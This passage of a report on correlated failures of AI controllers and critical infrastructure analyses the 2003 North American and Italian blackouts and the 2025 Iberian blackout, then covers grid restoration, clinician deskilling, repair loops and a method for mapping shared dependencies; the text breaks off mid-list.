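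Nagaraj and Lee's most surprising result is that agents can fail together without sharing a model. This happens if agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, because a rise in copying affects the whole fleet at once. They say that no experiment has tested whether AI agents do this. They cite a study in which language models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions in a trading game, compared with 46–51% for human professionals, so the ordinary level of copying may be low. All the numbers in their model are illustrative. The part of the model that describes how failure spreads also fits bad behaviour better than an outage, since an agent that has lost its hosted model can't persuade other agents.

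Grid research has developed threshold models further. *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (2026) covers the protective disconnections that caused the losses in Virginia. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) simulates how a site moves between operating modes, in enough detail to follow the electrical changes during a fault. According to the paper, a comparable set of models from a US national laboratory has not yet been validated against measured data.

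Two other studies look at data centres whose demand rises and falls together. *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) points out that this can happen at separate points on the grid if the same software schedules the sites' work. Du, Ardiles-Cruze and Mohammadi (2026), in *Evaluating Grid Resilience in the Era of Ever-Increasing Data Centers*, estimated the effect on a small test grid with damaged equipment. When data-centre demand coincided, the amount of electricity the grid failed to deliver rose by 34.4%, although total consumption was the same.

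None of these models appears to combine a shared threshold, a realistic fallback and a learned controller whose behaviour in an outage has been measured, although each of these exists separately. A researcher could install identical copies of a trained grid controller, like the ones tested earlier, across Korkali and colleagues' simulated grid and cut their communication during a cascade. Repeating the run with separately trained controllers would show how much the shared weights mattered.

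Such a model would also need testing against a real event. The disconnections of July 2026 are a good candidate, even though the devices followed fixed rules. A modeller who knew each site's settings should be able to reproduce both drops in demand, then remove the voltage rise from the simulation to see whether the later drop still happens.

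## What three blackouts show about automatic control

The grid absorbed the data-centre disconnections in Virginia, so they provide little evidence about how a disturbance becomes a collapse. Three blackouts provide more: North America in August 2003, Italy six weeks later, and Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Official investigators reconstructed all three, parts of them second by second. The automatic equipment followed fixed rules in each case, so any conclusion about learned controllers rests on analogy. The cases are also extreme, since grids withstand line faults every day.

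### North America: alarms that stopped without notice

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy relied on a computer system that collected readings from the grid and sounded an alarm when one passed a limit. The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

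| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm; the alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly tripped; FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
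| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and trips at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third does the same at 93% |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line trips and the failure spreads beyond Ohio |
| 16:12 | The north-eastern grid has split into several islands |

FirstEnergy's system had no way to report that its alarms had failed, so for over an hour the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. Most of the readings were still correct, and the operators could have checked them screen by screen had they known about the fault. Instead, they used outdated information to dismiss accurate warnings from their neighbours. Some paper charts kept scrolling with the pen stuck at the last valid measurement, which made the grid look steady.

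The backup server gave almost no protection. When the main server failed, its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved to the backup automatically, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. In the beta-factor model, β was close to 1 for this fault. A regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided an independent check, but its software for estimating the state of the grid produced no results between 15:05 and 15:41. Its model did not include an outage on a line elsewhere, which staff had to enter by hand.

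NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the blackout on the decisions of people and organisations, not on a failed alarm processor or a tree. That is fair, since FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees and its computer staff could have asked the control room whether the alarms worked. But the technical details still matter to controller designers, because an AI controller that received FirstEnergy's frozen measurements would have had plausible, steady inputs, like the outdated temperature in the earlier cooling example.

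An inexpensive remedy is to label every reading with the time it was measured and to have the alarm software send a regular signal to a separate device that sounds when the signal stops.

The failed servers also ran FirstEnergy's automatic controller, a program that adjusts the output of power stations to match demand. It was down that afternoon for two periods of about 13 minutes each, which the Task Force found had no apparent effect on the blackout. Operators were unable to respond because they had lost their monitoring without noticing.

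### Italy: a fallback tuned for a different hour

At 03:01 on 28 September 2003, electricity arced from a Swiss line to a tree, and the line tripped. Its power moved to neighbouring lines, loading one of them, Sils–Soazza, to about 110% of its capacity. UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, calculated in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) that Sils–Soazza could carry this overload for about 15 minutes.

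The operators did not know about that limit. Ten minutes after the first trip, the Swiss coordination centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to reduce its imports by 300 MW. The reduction took another ten minutes and was too small. Italy was using about 3,500 MW to pump water into reservoirs, and stopping the pumps would have been the appropriate response. At 03:25:21 Sils–Soazza also tripped after arcing to a tree. The remaining links were badly overloaded, and within about 12 seconds Italy had separated from the rest of Europe.

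Separation did not have to mean a blackout. Italy had an automatic plan for disconnecting first pumps and then customers as the frequency fell. In May 1993, after most of the country lost 4,100 MW of imports, the emergency plan had stabilised the grid. In 2003 it came close:

| Change after separation | Effect on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Imports lost | +6,650 MW |
| Italian generation that then tripped | +7,530 MW |
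| Pumps and customers disconnected | −10,900 MW |
| Adjustment by the remaining generators and demand | −1,400 MW |
| Shortfall left | about 1,900 MW |

The plan disconnected far more demand than the lost imports had supplied, but generators kept tripping. Two and a half minutes after separation, the frequency fell below 47.5 Hz, the level at which the remaining generators disconnect to prevent damage. Five generators had tripped earlier because their frequency settings were too cautious. They had supplied about 620 MW, so correcting those settings would have removed only about a third of the final shortfall.

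The plan also suffered from a form of distribution shift, because engineers had tuned its fixed rules for peak hours and it could not adapt to the time of day. At three in the morning, much of the demand was on circuits protected from disconnection by contracts and the law, so the plan had less to cut. UCTE nevertheless concluded that the plan had worked properly, while *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) discusses its misoperation. About 85% of its 1,300 frequency relays functioned normally, so most of the equipment worked as designed, but the design did not suit the conditions. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI controller by testing its fallback only at busy times.

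### The story about communications

Network scientists often give a different account of the Italian blackout. The review *Spatial Networks* (2010) describes the version behind the interdependent-network model, in which power station shutdowns disabled Internet nodes, and the loss of those nodes disabled more power stations. Buldyrev and colleagues attribute the blackout to this coupling, as does *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013). *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) still presents Italy as a typical case.

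UCTE's account does not support this version of the collapse. It attributes the separation to overloaded lines and a loss of synchronism, in which the Italian generators no longer turned in step with those in the rest of Europe. It attributes the generator trips to causes such as low frequency, low voltage and overheated exhaust gases. None of these required a communication failure, and the whole country was dark within three minutes of the second line's trip.

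At 06:31, three hours after the collapse, while power was being restored, a telecommunications outage left the control centre in Rome without data from the area around Florence and north of Rome. The outage later spread to Naples and Palermo, and some of the data did not return until 13:17. Exhausted backup batteries would explain the delay, although UCTE does not give this as the cause. UCTE says the first loss of data had little effect on restoration time, but that the later ones complicated work in the south, where remote-control problems also slowed switching.

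The evidence therefore points to an escalating failure, in which lost communications made recovery harder, rather than one in which each network's failures kept causing more failures in the other. The model's equations still hold for systems that match its assumptions, but Italy is poor evidence that real grids do. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* even applied its own method to the Italian network and found that the network was robust to total failure.

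### Spain and Portugal: disconnections that raised the voltage

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was Europe's first caused by cascading high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth on an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it.

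Half an hour before the collapse, power on the grid began to swing back and forth. The first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, repeated about every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, repeated about every five seconds. It was a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

Operators calmed the oscillations by reconnecting ten major lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures left each line carrying less power, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was too low during parts of the oscillations. Reconnecting the reactors required a person to decide and act. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was within its limits, but the grid had less protection against a rise in voltage.

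Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the final sequence from the 20 March 2026 report by an expert panel under ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
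| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and the grid collapses |

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units if it halved its output, and none if it disconnected. Either change raises the voltage, even if it is already high. A plant in voltage-control mode would absorb more as the voltage rose.

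The automatic defence plans then raised the voltage further. As generation disappeared, the frequency fell, and the plans disconnected customers to restore the balance. According to Power Magazine, they activated as designed. Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but it further reduced the flow through the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, attributes the plans' failure to the overvoltage.

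Portugal's rules require plants of this kind to help control the voltage, and no Portuguese generators disconnected before 12:33:18. The country still lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's. A well-designed controller can reduce the stress on a shared supporting system, but it needs its own fallback to keep running through a collapse that others cause.

### Protection settings and missing records

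Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435 kV, which left no margin. Others disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements. According to Digital Substation, some units tripped instantly based on a voltage measured away from the point where they joined the grid, so a brief local spike could disconnect them.

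These early trips complicate the previous argument for varied thresholds. Suppose ten plants trip at 431, 432 and so on up to 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.2 kV. When the voltage reaches 431 kV, the first plant trips and raises it to 432.2 kV, which trips the second, and so on until all ten have disconnected. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 0.8 kV, the failure would stop after one plant. Varied thresholds contain a cascade only if the gaps between them are larger than the disturbance each failure causes. Otherwise, the most sensitive device can trip all the others, so a high minimum threshold matters more than variety.

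The panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the seconds before the cascade. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that owners said they had no fault records and that many clocks were not synchronized closely enough to put events in order. Modern Power Systems reports that the panel had particular difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. The panel also lacked data on small rooftop systems, because grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

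The general mechanism is nevertheless well supported, since the recorded voltages, the fixed power factors and the panel's simulations all fit it. The causes of individual trips are less certain. For a fleet of learned controllers, investigators would also need each controller's exact inputs and the model version it was running.

The high voltage that contributed to the blackout also didn't count as a violation under a standard measure of severity. European rules count a voltage violation of this kind only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Anyone who monitors automatic controllers with measures designed for slower events could miss a failure in the same way.

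### The dispute over responsibility

The panel left the question of legal responsibility to national authorities. According to pv magazine, the panel's findings spread responsibility across the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, conventional power stations, renewable plants and the regulations.

Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that it had enough power stations connected to control voltage. The panel's findings partly support this defence, because several conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. But the operator's own reactors had to be switched manually, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that the operator had already identified that renewable plants were not providing voltage control and was waiting for regulators to approve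 a change. Bialek reports that the Spanish regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026.

Euronews (2026) reported that the blackout had raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants, though the government rejected claims that these had exposed the grid to a blackout. The evidence points to how the renewable plants operated rather than to their source of energy. They could have controlled the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. In the panel's simulations, the grid still lost synchronism even with much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators.

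### Time to act and lessons for learned controllers

All three blackouts combined the types of failure defined in the background section.

| | North America, 2003 | Italy, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Overgrown trees under three lines | Falling frequency at many generators | High voltage at many plants |
| Cascade | Each lost line loaded the others | Each lost line loaded the others | Each disconnection raised the voltage |
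| Escalation | Silent alarms delayed the response | Lost communications hindered recovery | Failed phone systems hindered recovery |
| Time before the rapid collapse | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | about 80 seconds |

Times in the last row are measured from the first major line trip in 2003 and from the final rise in voltage in 2025. In Ohio and Switzerland, operators had time to prevent the collapse but lacked the right information, so better monitoring might have been enough. In Spain, even well-informed operators could have done little after 12:32. Protection had to be automatic, which is why the panel recommends automatic switching of reactors. The Iberian blackout is therefore evidence for more automatic control as well as a warning about badly chosen settings.

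A learned controller might have managed the voltage better than fixed power factors did, but there had been no earlier European blackout of this kind to train it on. Its developers would have had to simulate one, including the other plants' reactions.

Testing one failure at a time would not be enough either. Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which says that the loss of any single component must not endanger the system. The Italian and Spanish grids both met this standard shortly before they collapsed, according to UCTE and Digital Substation. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, similarly found that in the blackouts it compared, a trivial event combined with other problems, such as equipment already out of service. A test that cuts off an AI controller's cloud service while everything else works is the equivalent of N-1. A harder test would also freeze some of the controller's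 readings, delay the people it calls for help and let the other controllers react.

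## When a simultaneous failure could become a catastrophe

The Iberian blackout cut power to two countries within seconds, yet nearly all customers had it back by the next morning. A joint failure of AI controllers would probably also be a costly disruption rather than a catastrophe, unless something prevented a similar recovery. Whether it became a catastrophe would depend on how many essential services stopped, how long they stayed down, whether people could do the controllers' work, and whether repairs needed the services that had failed. Most of the evidence comes from power cuts and from a study of doctors who use AI, because no known failure of AI controllers provides evidence on all four factors.

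### How many services stop at once

When one service fails, people usually fall back on another. A patient whose ambulance is stuck in traffic can phone for advice or, if they can't get through, ask a neighbour for a lift. These alternatives protect people much less when one event removes several of them in the same district.

*Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of overlap during the blackout of 28 April 2025. Dark traffic signals slowed ambulances, and most petrol stations could not pump fuel. Fire crews were busy freeing people trapped in lifts. Mobile networks became overloaded or failed, so some emergency calls did not connect and managers had trouble reaching off-duty staff. The account relies on news reports, official information and the testimony of emergency workers, so it is good evidence of what went wrong but gives little indication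 of how often these problems occurred.

A stalled robotaxi fleet mainly affects road traffic, while phones, water and hospitals keep working. If water companies, hospitals and phone networks all ran essential equipment on the same model, its failure would have an effect closer to that of a power cut. If the model only advised their staff, like the grid assistant in the background section, losing it would not stop these services.

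### How long the outage lasts

In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) compared the number of deaths with the number a statistical model predicted for the same days without a blackout. They estimated that Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected (95% interval 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, an increase of 2.4%. The authorities had confirmed only seven deaths there. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar but less certain estimate of 147 excess deaths, with an interval that includes zero.

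Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would otherwise have died a few days later. The weather was also mild. By comparison, deaths in Tokyo rose by about 11% in the three days after a typhoon cut the power in 2019.

Harm may grow faster than the length of an outage because reserves run out. The figures below come from Castro-Delgado and colleagues, the mobile industry association GSMA, and FERC (2017), a joint study with NERC of how operators would restart a grid without their control software.

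| Reserve | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Mobile sites with little backup power | under 30 minutes |
| Battery in a portable oxygen concentrator | 2 to 8 hours |
| Batteries at substations | typically at least 8 hours |

Spain and Portugal were without power for about ten hours, so some of these reserves ran out and others nearly did. Two hours into the blackout, about 12% of users on the worst-affected mobile operator had no service, and outages worsened into the evening. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, reports that one operator in Portugal greatly reduced its outages with robust backup power, while another with limited backup had a widespread collapse.

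Once their batteries run out, most sites depend on generators and therefore on fuel deliveries. An outage of several weeks would test whether suppliers could keep thousands of generators fueled, which a ten-hour outage barely does.

### Whether people can take over

People can take over from failed controllers only if the equipment allows manual operation and there are enough people who still know how to do the work. Staffing is the simplest limit to calculate. If one person normally supervises 40 machines, and each machine needs its own operator when run by hand, running them all at once takes 40 people.

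Grid operators appear fairly well prepared. All eight in the FERC study said they could restart their grids without the software that normally monitors and controls them, although it would take longer. Crews would travel to substations, operate switches by hand and report voltages by phone or radio. Some operators also planned for staff to track the state of the grid with coloured pins on paper diagrams. The operators had volunteered for the study and were mostly describing plans, so this is weaker evidence than a real restart would be.

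Old backup equipment is of little use if staff have forgotten how to operate it. Some Spanish emergency services had older radios that did not depend on the mobile network, but Castro-Delgado and colleagues report that staff were often unfamiliar with them.

The best-known evidence that AI itself may weaken human skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

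| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. According to Rogelberg (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

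The result calls for caution because the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or their patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not account for. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

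The last row of the table also complicates the explanation, because the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. The drop among the Polish doctors could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become worse even with AI, or their patients or workload had changed.

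If the AI did cause the decline, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than lost their skills. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Regular practice and a clear warning that the AI is off might solve the inattention. The study can't show how doctors who had trained with AI from the start would perform without it, and they would be the ones taking over in an outage twenty years from now.

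### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most large power stations need electricity to start, as FERC explains, so a grid that has completely collapsed can't simply be switched back on. Operators begin with the few stations that can start by themselves, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines. This procedure is called a black start. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) divides it into four phases:

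1. Operators split the dead grid into small sections, or islands.
2. A self-starting station in each island sends power to larger stations that can't start alone.
3. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks as generation grows.
4. They match the frequency and timing of neighbouring islands and join them together.

Reconnecting customers is risky because each block of demand lowers the frequency. Adding a district that uses 50 megawatts (MW) raises demand by a quarter on an island supplying 200 MW, but by only 0.2% on a grid supplying 25,000 MW. If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects customers again or the island collapses. Operators therefore have to choose between restoring power quickly and restoring it reliably.

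*Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, by Ortiz Noval, describes how power was restored at e-distribución, a Spanish distribution company where 10.6 million customers lost supply at 12:33 p.m. At first, the grid operator allowed the company to add only 25 or 50 MW at a time. It had reconnected 1% of its customers by 2 p.m. and half by about 10 p.m. In the south, power failed again and the operators had to restart from zero. Some of the first black-start attempts elsewhere also failed, according to Power Peak Digest, but Spain had eight working islands by 3:30 p.m.

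Communication is essential because one group of people adds demand and another controls generation. The control centre has to know that a power station is ready before it tells a substation to reconnect a district, and it has to learn the effect before it allows the next reconnection. Without control software, people have to do all of this by voice. The operators in the FERC study worried that mobile networks would be overloaded and that satellite phones might lack capacity, so most owned backup radio systems.

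### When repairs need what has failed

A repair loop arises when the tools for restoring a service depend on that service. For example, a gas-fired power station may need gas from a pipeline whose compressors run on electricity. In a December 2023 study quoted by Utility Dive, FERC and NERC warned that gas might be completely unavailable during a black start and suggested storing some in advance. Backup generators have a similar problem. One operator in the 2017 study pointed out that fuel trucks may be parked in garages whose doors need electricity to open.

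A loop can turn a moderate delay into a long one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 240 substations with eight-hour batteries and can restore 30 an hour by remote control. It finishes in eight hours, just as the batteries run out. If poor communications halve its speed, 120 substations are still waiting when the batteries run out, and crews have to take a generator to each one. At five an hour, this takes another 24 hours. Halving the speed of remote restoration has therefore quadrupled the total time, from eight hours to 32.

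AI could add new loops. A utility might use a hosted model to plan the order of switching or to assign repair crews. The model needs a data centre with power, and the control room needs a working network to reach it. A data centre's own generators reduce this risk but don't remove it. Internet Society researchers found that generators at one major data centre began to fail hours into the Iberian blackout. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes another possible loop, in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on.

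Customers' learned controllers could also disrupt a restart. If 20,000 car chargers in a district each draw 7 kW as soon as the power returns, they add 140 MW at once, nearly three times the larger step allowed in Spain. Having each charger wait a random time before starting would prevent this at almost no cost.

These loops are avoidable if someone looks for them in advance. The operators in the 2017 study said that their self-starting stations did not need the grid's control software, and some kept printed instructions at the substations. A utility that uses AI to plan a restart could also print the plan beforehand. The greater danger is that the utility gradually stops maintaining the manual method because the AI works so well.

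### How severe the outcome could be

Researchers disagree about how far such a failure could go, partly because they mean different things by "catastrophe". In the failure-mode analysis cited in the background section, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recoverable disasters from human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's influence over civilisation's future.

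On their account, correlated failures alone do not establish any of the three. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow would have to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation all failed, even though people live in many places and under very different conditions. By this standard, a month-long blackout across a continent could kill very many people without being existential, if the survivors could rebuild.

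People could permanently lose influence without any outage if institutions handed over so many decisions to AI that people could no longer take them back. An outage might even interrupt this process by showing people how dependent they had become.

Kolt and colleagues give more weight to rare, extreme losses. They argue that connected systems with feedback are prone to cascades much larger than ordinary experience suggests. One of their examples is a power cut that disrupts the internet, causing further power cuts. The Italian blackout is weak evidence for that loop (see the previous section), but their general argument doesn't depend on it.

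Rare, very harmful failures could account for much of the average harm if failures become less common slowly enough as severity rises. If failures at least ten times as harmful are one-tenth as common, each tenfold range of severity contributes the same average harm per year, including ranges that nobody has yet observed. If they are one-hundredth as common, each range contributes a tenth as much as the one below it, and the largest failures hardly affect the average. There have been too few failures of AI controllers to tell which pattern they follow. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from small incidents, but it does not show that a very large one is likely.

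*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon et al., 2015) argues more broadly that separate stresses can build up in several systems at once and then combine into a crisis that spreads around the world. Its examples are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–2009. On this view, an AI outage would be most dangerous when it coincided with other trouble, such as a heatwave or a fuel shortage, and most incidents would give little idea of the worst case.

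The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a narrower scope and no separate section on the subject, and its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. It also describes a dilemma that applies here. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Measures such as printed restart plans and random delays largely avoid this dilemma because they cost little and are also useful in ordinary power cuts.

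### The case for expecting recovery

Recent experience gives sceptics a strong case. After a complete collapse, Portugal restored its grid in 12 hours and Spain in 16. According to pv Europe, the expert panel credited thorough procedures, fallback strategies and the commitment of everyone involved. At e-distribución, about 850 people carried out some 25,500 operations, with no errors or safety incidents according to Ortiz Noval. That is the company's own account, but the fast recovery supports it. Many hospitals used generators to keep their diagnostic equipment and medical records working, and emergency services suspended non-urgent transport to free ambulances.

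The failures of AI systems described earlier were smaller. Outages of hosted models mostly lasted hours, and people were able to move stalled robotaxis. The Wuhan fleet stayed out of service for about four months because the company and the authorities were cautious, but the city had other transport.

Operators also learn from blackouts. T&D World reports that investigations of major blackouts have led to better standards, and calls the black-start capability of the 1960s incredibly low in retrospect. A 2018 study of nine US utilities found that they had enough self-starting stations, although some had fewer than they did ten years earlier, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E made recommendations on black-start capability, testing and communication. Learning can be slow, as the solar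 inverters showed, but a disruption that ends within a day gives operators the chance to prepare for a worse one.

On this evidence, a joint failure would most likely cause a day or a week of disruption. A sceptic can reasonably ask anyone who predicts something worse which part of the recovery would fail.

### What recent events did not test

Iberia restored its power with help from the rest of the European grid, which had kept running. Catalonia's restoration began from the connection with France. A flaw in a model used across the continent could affect neighbouring countries at the same time, leaving each less able to help the others. Iberia's equipment also seems to have survived largely intact, since power stations could restart the same day. Replacing damaged transformers or generators would have taken much longer.

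Severe weather would worsen the outage and make the repair harder. The Texas winter storm of 2021 affected some of the self-starting stations that a black start would have needed, according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC study looks at resources needed to recover from blackouts*. The cold was a common cause in the earlier sense, because it strained the grid and also affected some of its backup.

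The people who restored power in Spain already knew how. When substations in Andalusia lost their remote connections, the company could send staff who had worked on such equipment before. No recent event has tested an essential service whose staff had always relied on AI, or one that had dismissed most of the people who used to do the work.

No recent blackout has tested how a grid full of learned controllers behaves during a restart. A small island, meaning a section of the grid running on its own, has larger swings in frequency than a normal grid, so the controllers would face unusual conditions again as power returned. If their training had not covered such conditions, they might all stop a second time and black out the island. Engineers could then need to install older software or disable the controllers one by one, without relying on network access.

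## How the shared dependencies could be mapped

Utilities can avoid many repair loops by finding them before an outage, which requires a map of what each controller depends on. Infrastructure engineers have drawn such maps for decades, and financial regulators in Europe now make banks keep records that contain some of the same information. Such mapping has barely begun for AI. Trout and colleagues list basic figures that nobody systematically tracks, such as the share of AI agents that rely on the same two or three cloud companies, or on the same outside tools and data. The available evidence therefore mostly concerns supplier records, not the behaviour of learned controllers.

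### A procedure in five steps

Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies*, a US framework from 2015, divides dependencies into upstream, internal and downstream. Upstream dependencies are the services that a site receives, internal ones link its own parts, and downstream ones are the customers that need what it produces. Someone mapping AI controllers could use the same categories:

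1. List the controllers and the function each one serves. "Keeps the water tanks at least half full" is more useful than a product name, because it shows what people would lose.
2. Record each controller's dependencies. For a pump controller, the mobile network that carries the tank readings is upstream. The computer that turns its decisions into pump speeds is internal, and a hospital that uses the water is downstream.
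3. Ask each supplier who supplies it, and continue until the answers stop producing new names.
4. Add the controller's settings and its fallback, including the level of disturbance at which it stops and how long the fallback can last.
5. Look for anything that many controllers depend on, by whatever route.

The downstream entries reveal repair loops. For example, if an AI controls the water supply of the data centre it runs on, the data centre appears on both its upstream and downstream lists. These entries are easy to neglect because they don't affect whether the controller keeps running.

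Petit and Verner (2016), in *Critical infrastructure interdependencies Assessment*, call the analysis of interdependencies complicated, time-consuming and costly. They recommend starting with a whole region or industry to find the systems that matter most, then examining individual sites only within those systems. A city might begin with water and emergency calls and leave office cooling for later. This saves a lot of effort but could miss a supplier that nobody thinks of as important.

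### Five controllers and six supporting systems

The table covers five AI controllers in an invented town. It leaves out electricity because every site has its own generator. An X means the controller stops if it loses the service for longer than its fallback lasts. The login service sells only to other suppliers, so its column was empty in the first version of the map. The entries in brackets were added later.

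| Controller | Mobile network | Map service | Cloud region | Weather feed | Hosted model | Login service | Fallback lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | X | X | | | | (X) | no time |
| Water pumps | X | | | | | | 12 hours |
| Warehouse robots | | | X | | | (X) | 30 minutes |
| Office cooling | | | X | X | | (X) | 4 hours |
| Purchasing agent | | | | | X | (X) | no time |
| Controllers that would stop | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |

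In the first version, no single loss stops more than two controllers. Stopping all five takes three losses (the mobile network, the cloud region and the hosted model), because the pumps, the warehouse robots and the purchasing agent each have only one X, and each X is in a different column.

The mapper then learns that the map service, the cloud region and the hosted model all check their customers' passwords through the same login service. Losing that service stops four controllers, although none of their owners has a contract with it. Losing the login service and the mobile network stops all five. If each service has a long outage on one day in 100, independently of the others, all five controllers stop on about one day in 10,000 (once in 27 years) instead of one in a million (once in 2,700 years).

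The last column shows how the damage grows with time. An hour without the login service stops the robotaxis, the warehouse robots and the purchasing agent, and after four hours the office cooling stops too.

The map also helps the town choose a remedy. If the cloud region moved to a different login service, or the pumps had a second mobile network, stopping every controller would again take three losses. The town can pick whichever change is cheaper.

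Six services have only 64 combinations, which can be checked by hand, but 60 services have more than a billion billion. A quick method is to choose the service whose loss stops the most controllers, then the one whose loss stops the most of the remaining controllers, and so on. This usually finds a small set of services, though not always the smallest.

A plain X doesn't show that a controller has two suppliers. Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a backup ready with a different model provider. If the purchasing agent has one, the map should show that the agent stops only when both models fail. But if both providers use the same login service, the agent still has an X in the login service's column.

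### Ranking dependencies by how replaceable they are

The dependencies on a long map need to be prioritized, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a way to do this for financial firms. Much AI regulation focuses on whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. Shelby argues that a bank can meet all these standards and still have no fallback when its model provider fails.

The method has five steps, which build on existing British rules. These already require financial firms to identify their important services and decide how much disruption to each they could tolerate. Under Shelby's method, a firm would:

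- link each AI system to the services that need it
- rank the systems
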